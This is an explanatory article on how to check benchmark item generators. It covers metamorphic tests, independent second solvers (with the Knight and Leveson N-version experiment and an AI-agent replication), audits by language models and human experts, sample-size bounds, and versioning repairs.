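Every generator in Reasoning Core has a routine called validate(). It tests that reference answers earn full credit, that prompts are not empty, that a garbled answer does not crash the scorer, and that scoring still works after the program saves and reloads an item. It also tests that generating an item does not reset the random numbers that the rest of the program uses, which could make supposedly random items repeat. Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not show that an answer is correct or unique, or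 that a model cannot guess it from some pattern. The checks contain no knowledge of any particular subject because all 50 generators have to pass the same ones.

*Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) adds tests for each subject. A language model wrote generators for planning problems, in which a solver must find a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as truck journeys that deliver every package. A program tested each generator and returned the error messages to the model, which wrote an improved version. This cycle continued for ten minutes per generator.

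| Type of bug | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| Code | The generator loads, runs without errors and finishes in time |
| File | Planning software can read the problem, and it has the requested number of objects |
| Quality | The starting state does not already meet the goal, and a quick estimate does not show the goal to be out of reach |
| Constraint | The problem obeys the rules of its subject (a truck is in exactly one place) and any extra requirements |

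The team built 20 generators for ten subjects, half of them with extra requirements. The final version of each generator passed every test on all 200 trial problems. The model calls cost about $4 in total.

The quality tests can still let an impossible problem through, because the quick estimate ignores anything that an action uses up or undoes. For example, if two bolts need tightening and the only spanner breaks after one use, the problem has no solution. It still passes because the estimate doesn't account for the breakage, whereas an exact solver would reject it.

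A generator can also pass by avoiding difficult cases. One that returned the same valid problem every time would never fail, so Müller and colleagues also measured variety and included it in the feedback. Even so, their generator for a floor-painting problem always created just one robot, so its tests don't cover problems with several robots.

Another automatic check compares the labels of identical items. In PolicyGuardBench, a model must decide whether a summary of an agent's actions violates a policy. In the benchmark's stricter release, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of test records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least one label in each group, and with at least 61 of the 11,545 test labels overall. The check does not show which labels are wrong, and it works only where a benchmark contains duplicates.

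### Metamorphic tests

A tester can use a generator to create related items on purpose. In a metamorphic test, the tester changes a problem in a way that has a known effect on the answer, then checks that the answer changes as expected. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of a 1998 report, introduced the method for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance.

The lowest cost for the three-node network from earlier is 9, but a solver that ignores capacities returns 8. The table shows three metamorphic tests of that solver.

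| Change to the network | What must happen to the lowest cost | Correct solver | Solver that ignores capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 8 |
| Double every cost | It doubles | 18 | 16 |
| Rename the nodes | It stays the same | 9 | 8 |
| Set the capacity from A to B to 0, or delete that arc | Both versions cost the same | 12 and 12 | 8 and 12 |

An arc with zero capacity is equivalent to no arc, so the mismatch between 8 and 12 proves that the solver is faulty, even if the tester doesn't know that the right answer is 12. The faulty solver passes the other two tests because doubling costs and renaming nodes do not involve capacities. A good set of metamorphic tests therefore needs at least one test for every rule in the problem.

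The expected effect also has to be right. Testers often guess it, according to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), so a failed test may only mean that the guess was wrong. Optimisation is unusual because many of its relations can be proved mathematically. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) points out that problems with several best solutions need particular care. If two network plans had the same lowest cost, a correct solver might return a different one after someone renamed the nodes, so the test should compare the plans' costs rather than the plans themselves.

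Testers can apply metamorphic testing to the exact solvers that generators rely on. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) describes rewriting a set of constraints in a simpler but equivalent form. The solver must reach the same verdict on both versions and should not take longer on the simpler one.

Metamorphic tests can also cover the renderer. For the calendar questions whose prompts print the starting year for both dates, a tester could make two records that start on 29 December 2022, one ending on 4 January 2023 and the other on 4 January 2024. The reference answers are 5 and 266 weekdays, but both prompts give the end date as 4 January 2022, so the fault shows up as two identical prompts with different answers. SynthCorp's test of adding rows to a frozen table uses the same principle.

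These tests can only show that a program contradicts itself. A tax program that charges 20% when the legal rate is 22% can pass any number of them, because it applies the wrong rate consistently. To find that mistake, someone has to check the program against the law.

### A second solver

To bring in outside information, another programmer can write a solver from the finished prompt, without seeing the record or the original code. If the two solvers disagree on an item, at least one of them is wrong or the prompt is unclear. This check would expose the calendar fault, because the end date in the prompt is almost a year before the start. A second solver that read the record would miss the fault, since the dates there are correct.

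It also helps if the second solver uses a different method. In the minesweeper example, where the original solver misses both mines, a second program could try all eight arrangements of the three hidden squares and keep the one that fits. This would be too slow for a large board, but a small board is enough to reveal that the original solver is missing rules.

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies of how language models help judge software, Mughal and Bilal (2026) rank such comparisons by independence. Comparison with a separately developed reference program comes first, followed by comparison among existing programs, and then by agreement among several programs that one model wrote. Their ranking is conceptual, not measured, but experiments support their concern about shared mistakes.

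*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. At the time, some engineers proposed running two versions of a safety program on large numbers of inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. This would avoid the work of calculating correct outputs, but it assumes that the two versions rarely fail together.

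To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

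Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are easier to get wrong than others. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 180° and forgot that the angle can also be 0°. Studying at the same university does not explain the shared faults, because all those Knight and Leveson had analysed by then affected programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not think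 an unclear specification was the cause either.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a version that passed the 200 tests. In the main run of a million inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

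Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but the smallest circle that contains the points can be much smaller. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle of radius 1 is enough. Changing the programming language did not remove the problem. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

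Majority voting among generated programs works somewhat better when the programs come from different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

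A second solver is still worth having. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Unlike engineers who rely on a vote, benchmark makers can stop and investigate every disagreement. They miss a joint failure only if both solvers give the same wrong answer, and Knight and Leveson's count of joint failures includes inputs on which the wrong answers may have differed.

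Treating agreement between solvers as proof that an answer is correct is risky. If two solvers are each wrong on 1% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 item in 10,000. These experiments suggest that the true rate could be many times higher, and that the shared errors would fall on the items that are easiest to get wrong.

### Models and people as auditors

To audit Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 read the source code, prompts, reference answers and scorers. They also had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer rendered items at the two lowest difficulty levels. Whenever it received less than full credit, a stronger model examined the case and then a person reviewed it. The team reproduced each confirmed fault by hand, reduced it to the smallest example that still showed the problem, and added a regression test, which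 reruns that example after later code changes.

This kind of audit is far more efficient when the items are easy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. A model that gets 2% of easy items wrong will disagree with about 20 of the 980 correct answers as well as the 20 wrong ones, so about half of the disagreements will involve a wrong reference answer. If the items are so hard that the model fails half of them, it will disagree with about 490 correct answers, and only 4% of the disagreements will involve a wrong one.

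The method misses some errors. The Game of Life scorer in Reasoning Gym gives full credit to any answer, so no answer would trigger a review, and someone has to find the mistake by reading the code or submitting nonsense. The method would also miss faults that appear only at higher difficulty levels, and any misconception of the generator's author that the model repeats, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space.

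*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that looks for contradictions in a task without having a model attempt it. BenchGuard gives a language model the instructions, the reference program, the scorer and a description of the computer environment, and has it check whether they agree. In one data-analysis task that had been through several rounds of human review, the instructions named a file of heart recordings, but the reference program read a different file. Like Auto Benchmark Audit, BenchGuard can also use the work of tested agents as evidence.

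On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks, the audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed. This is good evidence that the tool finds real faults, but it does not show how many it misses. To estimate that, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 separate issues.

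| Auditing model | Expert-identified issues matched exactly (of 24) | Findings reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

The models found different issues, so using all five was much better than using only the best one. But they also reported many findings that the experts had not. Tu and colleagues went through 272 such findings in under an hour. Only 24 were strong candidates for real inconsistencies, and these covered just five separate problems because several models had reported the same ones. Most of the others were warnings about scoring, debatable scientific choices or minor requests for clarification.

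BenchGuard's approach is better suited to finding drift than shared errors. The model can find a shared error only if the prompt contradicts the faulty rule or the model already knows the correct rule.

A model's disagreement with the reference answer is a reason to check the item. The reference may be wrong, but the model may also have made a mistake, the question may have two reasonable readings, or the scorer may have misread a correct answer. Xiao and Cai rejected one proposed correction to a ConditionalQA answer as a false alarm. Agreement between several models does not show which answer is right, because they can share an error. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that one language model's answer is external to another model but not independent of it.

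Human experts can also be wrong. In one BIXBench task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models detected this, but the experts had missed it in their review. In another task, the experts added an instruction to give the answer as a decimal, although the scorer already accepted a percentage.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend a verdict. Xiao and Cai apply a similar standard by giving, for each fault they report, a complete example, its effect on the marking, and a comparison or a trace through the source that isolates the cause. For example, they showed that a WorkArena++ scorer accepts a two-hour gap between requests, and they also tested a related task whose scorer correctly rejects one. This confirmed that the fault was a wrong limit for one type of task, not a general failure to check gaps.

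### How many items to check

People can usually check only a small sample of what a generator produces. If a share p of its output is faulty, the chance that n items drawn independently at random contain no faulty ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 150 items are checked and none has an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.98%. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be just under 2%, which would mean almost 200 faulty items in a benchmark of 10,000.

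If a fault affects 1% of a generator's output, 100 random items will all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A sample needs 299 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item. A fault of this kind escaped testing in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where the worst program failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%, but had passed its 200 acceptance tests. The chance of passing them all at that failure rate was about 14%.

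These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every faulty item. If the reviewer notices only four in five, the bound for 150 clean items rises from 2% to about 2.5%. The items also have to come from the whole range of the generator's output. If all 150 use the same template, they provide no evidence about the other templates.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to cover many templates. Reasoning Gym has 105 generators, so a fault that ruins every item from one of them affects just under 1% of an evenly mixed collection. A random sample of 100 items would miss that generator about 38% of the time. Taking one item from each generator would always include it.

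The calendar fault is harder to find, because it affects only periods that cross the New Year. If 2% of the periods did so, 50 random calendar questions would miss them all with probability 0.36. It is better to generate such questions deliberately. Developers can list every template, difficulty level and code branch, along with special cases such as zero, ties and the end of a year, and then generate several items for each. For the bankruptcy problems in OpenExempt, the list would have to include married couples.

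A sample like this is good for finding faults, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because its proportion of unusual cases is much higher than the benchmark's. That estimate requires a separate random sample.

### Repairing a generator without losing old results

After correcting a generator, its makers need to know which items have changed. They cannot work this out from the random seed alone, because the same seed can produce a different item after an update to the generator or a library it uses. Sileo and colleagues use fixed versions of outside software, store the accepted items, and record the generator's version and seed for each experiment. They also record a "behavior hash", which appears to be a checksum for detecting changes in what a generator does.

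The makers can then run the old and new versions of the generator with the same seeds and compare the items' checksums. A correction to the printed year should change only the calendar questions that cross the New Year. If other questions change too, the repair may have introduced a new fault. This comparison works best if every item has its own seed, because if all the items draw from one sequence of random numbers, a repair that draws one extra number will change every later item.

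Researchers next decide whether existing results are still usable. Benchmark Audit and Revision (BAR), Xiao and Cai's collection of corrections to the benchmarks they examined, separates repairs that leave the question unchanged from those that alter it. Researchers can rescore the saved responses if only the reference or the scorer changes, but they need new responses if the input shown to the model changes, because the model might have answered the corrected question differently.

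The same distinction applies to faults in generators:

| Fault | Repair | Existing responses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing zero rule in RuleArena Tax | Correct 27 reference answers | Mark again |
| Game of Life scorer accepts anything | Compare the answers properly | Mark again |
| Minesweeper references omit some mines | Complete the lists | Mark again |
| Calendar prompts print the wrong year | Print the right year | Replace for the affected items |
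| Futoshiki signs contradict the stored grid | Derive the signs from the grid | Replace for the affected items |
| LegalBench excerpt lacks the tax rates | Restore the rates | Replace for the affected items |

Some changes create a different task. In the airline part of RuleArena, the instructions do not specify how to choose among several ways of allocating baggage. Adding a rule to choose the cheapest removes the ambiguity, but it also gives the model a new problem to solve, so the new score is not a corrected version of the old one.

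Other faults have no certain repair. Xiao and Cai recalculated the disputed amounts in OpenExempt, but the new values depend on its original annotations of which exemptions apply, and those annotations still need review. BAR leaves an item unresolved when the evidence does not support any answer. Researchers who exclude such items should report the original and remaining item counts, because the exclusion changes what the score covers.

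A repaired scorer needs a test to confirm that it changes only the intended verdicts. When Xiao and Cai corrected the handling of zero in LegalBench's tax questions, no verdict changed on the 92 questions whose reference answer was not zero. Their revised scorer for ConditionalQA, which counts missing answers as wrong, gave the same scores as the original on eight published sets of complete answers.

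A benchmark's makers need each model's saved responses to rescore it without running it again. If they stored only total scores, they would have to rerun every model after even a one-line correction to the scorer, and some models might no longer be available by then.
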